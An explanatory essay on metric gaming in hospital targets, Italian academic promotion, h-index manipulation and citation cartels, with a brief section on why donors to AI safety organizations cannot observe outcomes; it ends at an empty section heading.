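# Metric gaming in science funding and charity evaluation, and what carries over to AI safety organizations

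## What metric gaming is and how researchers detect it

Metric gaming means improving a metric, a number people use to judge work, without improving what it is meant to measure, or even while making that worse. A scientist can raise their citation count without doing better science. A charity can lower its overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes to management and fundraising, without helping anyone more. Researchers have documented metric gaming in hospitals, schools and police forces, and in science funding and charity evaluation, where people pay for results they seldom see.

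Funders rely on numbers because the results they want are hard to observe. A donor to a charity abroad cannot know how the people it serves would have fared without it. The value of basic research may take decades to become clear, and competent reviewers can disagree about the same proposal now. Numbers are available by the grant deadline, and they also make decisions easier to defend. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), drawing on older writing about the "audit society", observes that institutions lean on formal indicators because these are legible and defensible when the institutions are held to account. A program officer can more easily justify rejecting an applicant for having few papers than for doing shallow work.

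### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set money supply targets to control inflation. There were several measures of the money supply, and each bank tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls this in a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He writes that the oil shock and a property boom might explain some of the breakdowns, but that they looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography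 lists the conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The law concerns real regularities rather than flukes, and Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is stronger than the original. A milder claim is easier to defend, namely that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by changing its value, to a degree that has to be determined case by case.

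In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programs, proposed a related law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they face to corrupt it, and the more its use tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He went further than Goodhart by claiming that the activity gets worse along with the measure. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees based on the pupils' test gains. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the children knew and the children got worse lessons.

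Manheim and Garrabrant group the ways a metric can diverge from a goal into four variants. They caution that these variants do not match what was first discussed under either law.

- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect metric also selects for luck. Write the metric as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. If noise and merit both follow a bell curve and vary equally among applicants, one who scores 20 points above average is, on the best estimate, only 10 points better than average.
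- Extremal: a relationship that held at ordinary values fails at extreme ones. An instrument may under-read once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Likewise a charity that cuts its overhead from 40 percent to 25 may be shedding waste, while one that reports 2 percent may have no accountant.
- Causal: the person using the metric intervenes and thereby breaks the link. Someone who sites windmills by a model of wind speed can build so many that they change the wind.
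- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own respond to the metric. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Only adversarial failure involves gaming. If a funder finds that its most-cited grantees do unremarkable work, the cause may be regression to the mean. Similarly, central banks that picked the money measure with the steadiest record probably picked one whose record was partly luck.

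### Four responses other than improvement

When a metric rises after someone attaches a reward to it, people may have got better at the job, or they may have responded in one of four other ways. English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s provide unusually clear examples of most of these. The government gave each health organization a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers who scored badly risked being fired. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects the evidence on what followed.

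Effort shift means moving real work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The theory of effort shift comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal, who pays, sees only noisy signals of that effort. In the central case, how hard the work is for the agent depends only on total effort, so the agent has no preference between tasks. Suppose a scientist on a flat grant is willing to work 50 hours a week and splits them between writing papers and checking results. The funder then adds a bonus per paper but pays nothing extra for checking, which it cannot measure.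 The scientist now earns more by spending every hour writing, and stops checking. If unchecked papers are worthless, the bonus has destroyed the value of the grant. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the principal has a good, objective measure of part of the job. The effect is weaker for real scientists because they care about being right, but it still holds that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it for time.

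Relabelling means describing unchanged activity in a way that scores better. English hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for every emergency patient they admitted, and some moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

Fabrication is reporting output that does not exist or is fake. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that in a third of services somebody had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

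People can raise a metric by colluding with others. Campbell, citing the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, described American police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a stack of unsolved burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed. The equivalent in science is a citation cartel, a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their citation counts.

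The boundaries between these kinds of gaming are not sharp. The rules were ambiguous about when an ambulance's clock started, so a service that chose the latest permissible moment was relabelling, while one that recorded an eight-and-a-half-minute journey as seven minutes was fabricating. Both practices could make a service appear to have met its target. Bevan and Hood point out that an overseer who sees only that an organization has met its targets cannot distinguish good work from neglect of whatever isn't measured, from "hitting the target and missing the point", or from doctored data.

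### Hard cases and the problem of intent

Researchers who cite their own earlier papers raise their citation counts. If the new work builds on the old method and readers need to find it, the citation records real use of the research, as it is supposed to. It becomes gaming when the earlier paper has no bearing on the new one. Discounting all self-citations does not solve the problem. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) presents scores that separate citations by how close the citing authors are to the cited author, and acknowledges that if institutions adopted these scores for evaluation, researchers would start to avoid citing relevant work by their own co-authors. That would also be gaming, because it would leave out citations that readers need.

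If a charity director spends 60 percent of the week on programs and 40 percent on management, the charity should divide the director's salary between the two in the same proportion. Doing so isn't gaming the metric, even though it improves the charity's overhead ratio. It becomes relabelling if the charity changes the split to 90 and 10 while the director's week stays the same.

Effort shift is harder to classify as gaming, because something real does improve. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured waiting times. Emergency patients in those weeks did see a doctor sooner. Whether the hospitals gamed the metric depends on what the cancelled operations were worth and whether any improvement lasted after the measuring stopped. Some health economists use a separate term for this. The OHE, a British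 health-economics institute, treats "output distortion" as a separate concern from gaming. Under the definition used at the start, effort shift counts as gaming when the unmeasured loss is at least as large as the measured gain. That is often impossible to establish, because nobody was measuring where the loss occurred.

These distinctions don't depend on intent, which is fortunate because there is rarely evidence of it. Government auditors found that nine English health trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes came from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure and others looked like deliberate manipulation, but both kinds made the published figures misleading to the public.

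Citation data raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026) matched 9,431 pairs of authors by subject and productivity, one publishing mostly in low-impact journals and the other mostly in high-impact ones. Authors in the low-impact group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often and returned citations 4.7 times as often. The rates are tiny, however, with co-author citation at about 0.4 percent in the low-impact group and 0.06 percent in the high-impact group. A handful of specialists on an obscure topic would also cite one another heavily. Spanakis and colleagues call some positions in the network "sycophant" and "beneficiary", but state that the labels describe structure and do not imply intent or misconduct.

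Motive still helps predict what people will do next. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" at least do not manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" share the controller's goals but manipulate the data when they have reason and opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals altogether. Bevan and Hood worry that honest triers will start gaming too once they see that gamers do well and that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

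### How researchers detect gaming

Researchers can't see motives in the data, so they look for patterns that honest improvement would be unlikely to produce. Much of the evidence on science and charities comes from four research designs.

One method is to compare people before and after a rule changes, alongside a similar group that the rule did not affect. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. Bevan and Hood could do something close to this because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt star ratings. By March 2003 almost no patients in England were reported as waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, where reported waits had not generally improved. Researchers have used the same method to study Italy's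 promotion rules for academics. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which may be false if only one group received a new budget that year. It also shows only that the rule changed the reported number, which could result from either shorter waits or rewritten waiting lists.

Bunching, an excess of results just inside a target, reveals more about how a metric was gamed. Ambulance response times, plotted by the minute, should decline unevenly but gradually, because nothing in traffic or geography makes eight minutes special. In the services that had corrected their records, the plot had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had recorded journeys of eight to nine minutes as meeting the eight-minute target. A researcher can estimate how many by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the data and counting the excess above it.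 A spike alone doesn't show whether people changed the record or the work. Waiting times in emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour target, though less dramatically, and some of that peak may consist of patients whom staff hurried to see at three hours and fifty minutes. The method also doesn't work for metrics without a threshold, such as a raw count of citations.

To check whether an organization's work has improved or only its records have, researchers compare its figures with a source it does not control. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that hospitals met the four-hour target for 96 percent of emergency patients, but in a survey only 77 percent of patients reported times within four hours. Part of this gap may arise because patients misremember or count from a different moment. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that part of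 the official gain was real. Spot checks of the records provide stronger evidence. Auditors who visited 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Such checks are rarer than one might expect. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, and may overlook manipulation to do so. England had no systematic audit of the data behind its star ratings.

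Where no second record exists, researchers can ask people what they did, but people have reason to lie. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes a technique that estimates how common a behavior or attitude is without asking anyone to admit to it directly. Survey researchers have used it on subjects such as racial prejudice and corruption. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them without saying which. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have added a citation because an editor told me to". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20 percent of respondents have added a citation for that reason.

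This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 20 percent, a direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The list version has a margin of about 13 points if each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, independently of the others. That loss of precision is often larger than the bias it removes. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions is typically under 10 points, and sometimes close to zero. The technique also estimates only the share of a group for whom the sensitive statement is true, without identifying individuals, and it fails if a longer list changes how people count.

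All four designs can mislead when the metric moves because the people or cases behind it have changed. Suppose a surgeon performs 80 routine operations with a 1 percent risk of death and 20 dangerous ones with a 6 percent risk. The expected death rate is 2 percent. If the surgeon turns the dangerous cases away, the rate falls to 1 percent, even though no patient has had better surgery and the 20 who stood to gain most have had none. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to take high-risk cases after death rates were published. A metric can also move across a whole field without any individual changing. Laboratories whose habits happen to yield many papers win more posts and train more successors, a process that Smaldino and McElreath likened in 2016 to natural selection. To tell changed behavior from changed selection, a researcher has to follow the same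 people through the change in the rules and separately count those who joined and those who dropped out.

### Organizations whose outcome nobody can observe

An AI safety organization is a research, policy or training group, usually a nonprofit, that works to reduce risks from advanced AI. Many are small and depend on a few donors. Those donors most want to lower the chance of catastrophe, but they can't observe that chance directly. Decades without a disaster could mean that the organization's work reduced the risk, that someone else's work did, or that the risk was always small. Donors can't compare the outcome with a world in which the organization did nothing, and experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk that there is no agreed baseline for a before-and-after comparison. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for a principal who never observes the returns and has to base the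 contract on other signals. For a donor to AI safety, those signals might be papers, trained researchers, meetings with officials and the opinion of other people in the field.

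## Self-citation and the h-index

Hiring and grant committees often compare researchers by their h-index, the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A few self-citations can make a large difference to the h-index, even when they barely change a total of several hundred citations.

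Suppose a scientist has six papers with 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 citations. The scientist's h-index is 4, because at least four papers have four or more citations but fewer than five have five or more. If the scientist's next paper cites the fifth paper, h rises to 5. Reaching 6 takes six self-citations, including that one: one to the fourth paper, two to the fifth and three to the sixth. A new paper can cite each old one only once, so this takes three new papers. The self-citations raise h by half but total citations by less than a fifth, from 34 to 40.

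Hirsch argued that self-citations distort h less than they distort total citations, because most go to papers too far above or below the cutoff to affect h. He conceded that scientists who wanted to raise their h would cite their own papers just below the cutoff. An extra point matters, since he estimated that a successful physicist gains about one a year and that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. He also found that total citations are usually three to five times the square of h. At a ratio of four, a scientist has about 400 citations with an h of 10 and about 484 with an h of 11. Most scientists therefore collect dozens of citations while gaining a point, but someone who knows which papers are one citation short may need only a few.

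### Merging and splitting profile entries

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, computes an h-index for anyone who sets up a profile. Profile owners can merge entries so that a preprint and the journal version of an article count as one, but they can also merge any two different articles. *The H-index can be easily manipulated* (2013) gives the example of a scientist with an h-index of 20 who merges two papers cited 11 times each. The merged entry can have up to 22 citations, which raises the h-index to 21 if the 20 papers that already count toward it have at least 21 each.

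In *H-Index Manipulation by Merging Articles* (2014), van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues tested whether merging articles could raise the h-index on the profiles of real AI researchers. Google Scholar counts an article that cites both halves of a merged entry only once, so the merged entry can have fewer citations than the two halves had in total. Every researcher in the sample could still have raised their h-index with three merges. A substantial increase usually required merging papers with very different titles, which a suspicious reader of the profile could spot. In a follow-up, *h-Index Manipulation by Undoing Merges* (2016), the same group studied how profile owners can split merged versions of a paper. If both versions have enough citations, they count as two papers. Each article split off adds at most one point to the h-index.

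These experiments tested what a profile owner could do, but they did not measure how many people do it. An owner can also undo a merge, leaving little trace. Self-citations stay in the published record, so researchers have studied them on a large scale.

### The Italian habilitation

Most of that research comes from Italy. Critics had long accused Italian universities of favoritism in hiring, so a 2010 reform law required anyone becoming an associate or full professor to first earn a national qualification, the habilitation. The first round opened in 2012.

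In 109 of 184 fields, mostly in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, the authorities scored candidates on journal articles, citations and the h-index, with adjustments for length of career. Candidates had to exceed the median for professors already at the rank they were applying for on at least two of the three indicators. Two of the three depend on citations, so every candidate who met the rule had to pass at least one citation threshold, and self-citations counted in full. In the other 75 fields, such as law, history and economics, the indicators were based on books and articles. Researchers could therefore compare fields where citations suddenly mattered with fields where they did not.

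The thresholds mattered for candidates' careers. *The Effectiveness of Promotion Incentives for Public Employees* (Nieddu and Pandolfi, 2021) reports that starting pay was about €35,000 for an assistant professor, €51,000 for an associate professor and €72,000 for a full professor. A five-member committee made the final decision and could reject a candidate who met the two-out-of-three rule or qualify one who didn't. In the fields that counted citations, fewer than 15 percent of candidates who missed the rule qualified in 2012. Rejected candidates had to wait at least two years before reapplying in the same field.

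### How much self-citation rose

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Citations counted towards habilitation in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering. They did not count in applied economics, which served as the comparison. In a summary of the work, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (2018), they give these increases in self-citations per article:

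| Field | Assistant professors | Associate professors | Full professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | +0.85 (179%) | +0.63 (91%) | +0.55 (43%) |
| Psychiatry | +1.88 (73%) | +1.24 (61%) | no strong growth reported |
| Genetics | +0.75 (33%) | no strong growth reported | no strong growth reported |
| Applied economics | no significant rise | no significant rise | no significant rise |

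The increase in self-citations fits the incentive. Assistant professors, who had the most promotions ahead of them, increased their self-citations the most in percentage terms. In all three fields that counted citations, the growth was stronger among scientists with relatively few citations. However, the comparison relies on a single discipline, economics, and economists may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the rules.

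Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich's *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* compares countries by "inwardness", which it defines as the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in that country. This measure picks up self-citation and any trading of citations among colleagues in the same country. The paper covers 2000 to 2016 and the G10, a group of eleven rich economies. Up to 2008, Italy's inwardness rose 1.8 percentage points, in line with the other countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose another 8.3 points, against an average of about 3.6 for the other ten. It reached 30.7 percent, second only to the United States, and Italy's increase was the largest in the group in 23 of 27 research fields. If Italy had kept pace with the others after 2008, its figure would have been about 26 percent, so the unexplained part is roughly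 five of every 100 citations to Italian papers.

Italy's inwardness curve turned upward around 2010, before the first habilitation round. Baccini and colleagues attribute the early rise to how inwardness is measured. The 2010 value covers citations to papers published in 2010, whenever those citations are made, and a scientist who starts self-citing in 2013 will mostly cite recent work. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means we can't date the change precisely from the curve.

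The largest study of individuals found a much smaller effect. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, tracked 15,037 professors in fields where citations counted and compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. Self-citations per paper rose by 9.5 percent on average, after adjusting for how many earlier papers each professor had available to cite, the number of co-authors and the breadth of their work. The average professor had made about 1.2 self-citations per paper, so the increase was about one extra self-citation for every nine papers. Over 41 percent of professors showed no increase, and only 22 professors showed an extreme one.

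### Why the estimates differ

Low starting points explain part of the gap between 179 percent and 9.5 percent. The managerial engineers' figures imply that assistant professors went from about 0.5 self-citations per article to 1.3, so a rise of less than one citation nearly tripled the rate. The absolute increase was larger in psychiatry, even though the percentage increase there was less than half as large.

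The populations also differ. Abramo and colleagues included only people who had held a post in every year from 2001 to 2017, which leaves out new hires and postdocs. Full professors, who had no promotion left to seek, made up more than a third of their sample. When they split the sample by what each group stood to gain, the average broke up:

| Status after the 2012 round | Rise in self-citations per paper |
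|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without a habilitation | 15% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors qualified for associate | 4.2% |
| Associate professors qualified for full | 3.3% |

Statistical adjustment accounts for some of the rest. Without it, the average increase among these professors was 20.9 percent. The number of earlier papers a professor could cite was by far the strongest predictor of self-citation in the model, and it grows over a career regardless of the rules.

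Abramo and colleagues had no untreated field to compare with, but some of their own groups can serve as controls. Associate professors who had already qualified for full professor had nothing more to gain from the habilitation. Professors still without a habilitation increased their self-citations by about 11 percent relative to this group. The increase was about 5 percent relative to full professors, but they are a poor baseline because they needed good indicators to sit on the committees. Even these comparisons may overstate the effect of the incentive. Before 2012, those who went on to qualify cited themselves 10 to 13 percent more than full professors did, and those who did not qualify cited themselves about 12 percent less. Regression to the mean could therefore account for some of the gap.

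A dispute over the country-level result was also partly about which scientists each side studied. D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, looked at a list of roughly 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists, about 2,300 of them Italian. The Italians' ratio of self-citations to citations from others was distributed much like that of Germans, French and Japanese. But 2.08 percent of the Italians cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them, compared with 0.21 to 0.56 percent in the other five countries examined. Most of these Italians ranked low on the list. D'Antuono and Ciavarella concluded that the problem was insignificant among the scientific elite and probably concentrated further down. Seeber and colleagues had found the same concentration, so the paper is weak evidence against the surge.

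### Other explanations for the rise

International collaboration can raise inwardness mechanically. If an Italian and a French scientist write a paper together, every later citation from either country counts as domestic for both. Baccini and colleagues found that this does not explain the Italian curve, because Italy's rate of international collaboration stayed low and showed no unusual jump.

Specialization is a harder explanation to dismiss. Scientists who narrow their focus have better reasons to cite their own work, because less of other people's work is relevant. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence on this, but thought it implausible that scientists in most fields would have specialized at the same time in Italy and nowhere else. Abramo and colleagues adjusted for specialization using the number of subject categories each professor had published in. Those categories are broad,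 so a biologist who went from studying several proteins to studying one would appear no more specialized.

Output grew too, and there is good evidence that the habilitation was a cause. Nieddu and Pandolfi compared assistant professors who had only just qualified in 2012 with others who had only just missed. Their records were nearly identical, so luck largely decided who qualified, but those who did now had the full professor thresholds to aim for. Over the next four years they published about six more papers each than those who had missed, an increase equal to 38 percent of the average, in journals of similar standing. Scientists who publish more have more chances to cite themselves and more of their own papers to cite. Abramo and colleagues adjusted for this, but Baccini and colleagues did not consider it among their alternative explanations. Some of the rise in inwardness could come from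 scientists writing more, because a country that publishes more also has more papers citing its own work.

*The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019), which the Italian evaluation agency partly funded, examined 35,673 articles by people who took part in the 2012 round. Self-citations per article rose after 2012 in 21 of 24 disciplines. In 10 of them, Peroni and colleagues considered the rise large enough that the new rules could have caused it. But one of the steepest increases, from 1.7 to 4.3, was in the arts and humanities, where the habilitation did not count citations, so something other than the new rules may have caused self-citation to rise in all these disciplines.

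This evidence is limited. The sample contained few arts and humanities articles from after 2012, and Peroni and colleagues sorted articles by journal, so some could be by scientists whose own field did count citations. In economics, average self-citation did not rise between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, which agrees with Seeber and colleagues.

The timing suggests that the habilitation was a cause. When Abramo and colleagues used their model to estimate each year separately, they found that self-citation jumped in 2013, the first year in which papers written under the new rules could appear in numbers. The rules most likely made Italian scientists cite themselves more, modestly on average and a good deal more among those who were short of a threshold. How much of this was gaming is unclear. As Abramo and colleagues point out, a scientist who knows that citations count may take more care to credit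 relevant earlier work, and they could not distinguish such citations from padding in their data.

### Whether it changed who was promoted

Self-citation is very unlikely to have had much effect on the 2012 round. The government published the criteria in June and applications closed in November, which was too soon for most people to write a paper padded with self-citations and get it through peer review. Peroni and colleagues note that scientists may have known the rules informally for a few years, so some could have started early. Any larger effect would have come in the later rounds.

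The size of the effect depends on which estimate applies. The assistant professors in Nieddu and Pandolfi's sample had published about 12 papers each in the four years before the first round. At that pace, the average increase that Abramo and colleagues found would add one or two self-citations in four years, which would matter only to a candidate whose h-index was one citation short of the next point. The rate for assistant professors in managerial engineering would add about ten self-citations, which a careful candidate could use to raise their h-index by a point or more. Many candidates were close enough to the thresholds for that to matter. Nieddu and Pandolfi found them clustered around the thresholds, as one would expect when the threshold is the median professor's record.

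If all professors cite themselves 10 percent more, the medians rise too and nobody gains. The ranking changes only when some professors inflate their citations and others don't. That is roughly what happened, and the 41 percent who did not increase their self-citations may have lost ground. To find out how many promotions depended on self-citations, someone would need to recalculate every candidate's indicators without them and count how many candidates fall below a threshold. Abramo and colleagues raise the question of unfairness but leave comparing the two groups' performance to future work.

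As a remedy, Seeber and colleagues would exclude self-citations from the totals and give less weight to repeated citations from the same author. Abramo and colleagues object that this would discard about ten legitimate self-citations for every one the rules may have added, and would penalize honest scientists who publish a lot in a narrow area. They would rather have editors and reviewers catch irrelevant self-citations. Excluding self-citations would also leave in the citations from other people that they attract. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each self-citation brings in about three of these within five years, presumably because it advertises the earlier paper.

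### Whether the h-index still tracks reputation

*The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* reports that several studies soon after Hirsch proposed the h-index found that it agreed reasonably well with other scientists' opinions of a researcher's work. But in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) analyzed millions of articles in four fields and found that the correlation between h-index and scientific awards had declined substantially.

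Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changing patterns of authorship, so it may not be an example of Goodhart's law. A paper with 50 authors and 100 citations adds 100 citations to each author's record, so scientists in large collaborations can build a high h-index from work to which each contributed a small part. Hirsch warned in 2005 that his index would treat such people "overly kindly". Some of the growth in author lists may be gaming, since adding their names to their research group's papers is an obvious way for scientists to raise their h-index, but large experiments also need many people.

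Koltun and Hafner found that an h-index computed after dividing each paper's citations among its authors tracked awards better than the other measures they tested. Using this version would not address self-citation, and it would give scientists a reason to leave colleagues off the author list.

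## Coerced, exchanged and purchased citations

How often scientists can cite their own work is limited by how much they publish, so they need other people to get more citations. In coerced citation, an editor makes authors cite the editor's journal before accepting their papers. Members of a citation cartel cite one another in exchange. Scientists can also buy citations from a vendor. All three practices are collusion, although an author under pressure from an editor takes part reluctantly.

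### The journal impact factor

Editors who coerce citations, and journals that trade them, mostly want to raise the journal impact factor. Clarivate, the company that runs the citation database Web of Science, publishes it every June. It is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in one year. For 2024 the formula is:

impact factor = (citations made in 2024 to anything the journal published in 2022 or 2023) ÷ (number of articles and reviews it published in 2022 and 2023)

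A high impact factor attracts authors and lets the publisher charge them more. Universities also use it to judge individual papers and researchers. In *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励*, Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told 张 (2026) that this is a misuse and that people do it because the number is so easy to understand.

A journal's impact factor counts only citations to articles from the previous two years. Suppose a journal publishes 100 articles a year, and in 2024 its 200 articles from the previous two years receive 400 citations. Its impact factor is 2.0. If the editor also publishes a review in 2024 that cites 100 of those articles, the impact factor rises to 2.5. If the review instead cites 100 of the journal's articles from 2015, the impact factor stays at 2.0. An article from 2022 counts only toward the impact factors for 2023 and 2024, so anyone arranging citations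 to raise an impact factor will direct them to articles from the previous two years.

Smaller journals also need fewer citations to raise their impact factor by a given amount. Ten extra citations add half a point for a journal with 20 articles in the two-year window, but a journal with 2,000 articles would need 1,000.

### Editors who demand citations

*Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012), a survey of researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business, is the best-known evidence on coercion. It counted a request as coercive only if the editor pointed to no gap in the manuscript's references, named no particular articles, and asked only for citations to the editor's own journal. About one in five of the 6,672 respondents said they had received such a request. Most respondents thought the practice was wrong, yet more than half said they would add superfluous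 citations before submitting to a journal known for such requests.

One in five may be too high, because researchers who had been coerced had more reason to answer. The figure also counts everyone who had ever been coerced, so the share of submissions that involve coercion must be much lower. On the other hand, the definition leaves out editors who are more specific about the citations they want.

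Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon's publishing empire* (2026) documents such a case. Riaz Agha, a surgeon in London, founded a group of surgery journals that instructed authors to name and cite the guideline they had followed when writing up their research. Agha and colleagues had written several of these guidelines and published them in the group's leading journal, the *International Journal of Surgery*. In 2022 a researcher in Indonesia submitted a case report to one of the sister journals, and Agha replied that it should cite his own paper on how to write case reports. The researcher added the citation. Another sister journal published 1,568 papers in 2024, and 1,509 of them cited Agha's work.

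Three of the guideline papers received 1,185 citations in 2022, which gave the *International Journal of Surgery* 3.4 of its 15.3 impact-factor points. These figures imply that the journal published about 350 articles and reviews in the two-year window, so less than 1 percent of its papers accounted for 22 percent of its impact factor. Agha's group updated the guidelines every two years, which kept a recent version inside the window.

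Some authors would have cited the guidelines anyway. Mario Malički, who works on research reproducibility at Stanford, told Retraction Watch that he supports broad requirements to cite guidelines, because anyone compiling a ranking can easily leave those citations out. Lokman Meho, the bibliometrician who helped with the analysis, objected to making authors cite them regardless of context. Two much-cited reviews on COVID-19 raised the impact factor by about five points, more than the guidelines did. Without the reviews and the guidelines, it would have been 6.9.

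Agha did not respond to requests for comment. Wolters Kluwer, which bought the journals in 2022, scrapped some of the citation requirements within a month of the investigation, according to Retraction Watch (2026).

### Journals that cite one another

An editor who coerces authors into citing the journal causes an obvious rise in its citations to itself. Citations from another journal look more like outside recognition. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, dates the first identified cartel of journals, which involved four biomedical titles, to 2012.

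In *The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* (2012), Phil Davis reported on a review article in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references. Of these, 445 went to papers that another journal, *Cell Transplantation*, had published in 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted toward its next impact factor. Another 44 went to *Medical Science Monitor*'s own papers from the same two years, and the remaining one went elsewhere. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*.

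Clarivate calls this citation stacking. When it finds a bad enough case it withholds the journals' impact factors for a year, which it calls suppression. It treats one journal as the donor and the other as the recipient, and publishes two percentages for each pair. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives these:

| Recipient | Donor | Share of the recipient's counted citations that came from the donor | Share of all the donor's citations to the recipient that fell in the two counted years |
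|---|---|---|---|
| *Chemical Methodologies* | *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* | 17% | 87% |
| *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology* | *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* | 31% | 83% |

The last column is more suspicious. If authors in the donor journals had drawn evenly on ten years of the recipients' papers, only about 20 percent of their citations would have fallen in the two counted years. Authors tend to prefer recent work, but seldom as strongly as the last column shows.

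### Citations for sale

Individual scientists can also buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for signs of citation fraud. They also surveyed faculty at highly ranked universities and confirmed that many use Google Scholar to evaluate other scientists.

The group then invented a scientist. They had a language model write 20 papers, each citing the other 19, and posted them online. Google Scholar counted the references, which gave the invented scientist 380 citations and an h-index of 19, well above the 10 to 12 that Hirsch had suggested for tenure. They also posed as this scientist and bought 50 citations from a company for $300.

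At $6 each, citations cost far less than they can be worth to someone a few short of a promotion threshold. The experiment proves that a market exists, but not how many scientists use it. Unless someone reads the citing papers, a buyer's record looks much like that of a scientist whose paper has suddenly become popular.

Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking who had cited her work when she found what appeared to be a reworded copy of one of her preprints. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes what she and two co-authors found. The copy's six authors did not exist, and many of its references had nothing to do with its subject. Similar fakes had appeared on several preprint servers. One conference paper that benefited had 91 citations at the time, all but four of them from preprint servers. Google Scholar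 had listed some of these citations even though the researchers could not find them in the citing articles. The preprint server SSRN has since removed all 15 of its fakes that cited this paper.

It is still unclear who posted the fakes. The two researchers who gained the most citations deny any involvement and say they asked SSRN to remove the papers. They may be telling the truth. O'Brien's co-authors acknowledge that anyone could use the same method to make a colleague look like a fraud. If evaluators punish scientists for suspicious citations, they will also give people a reason to send them to rivals.

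### What Clarivate's exclusions measure

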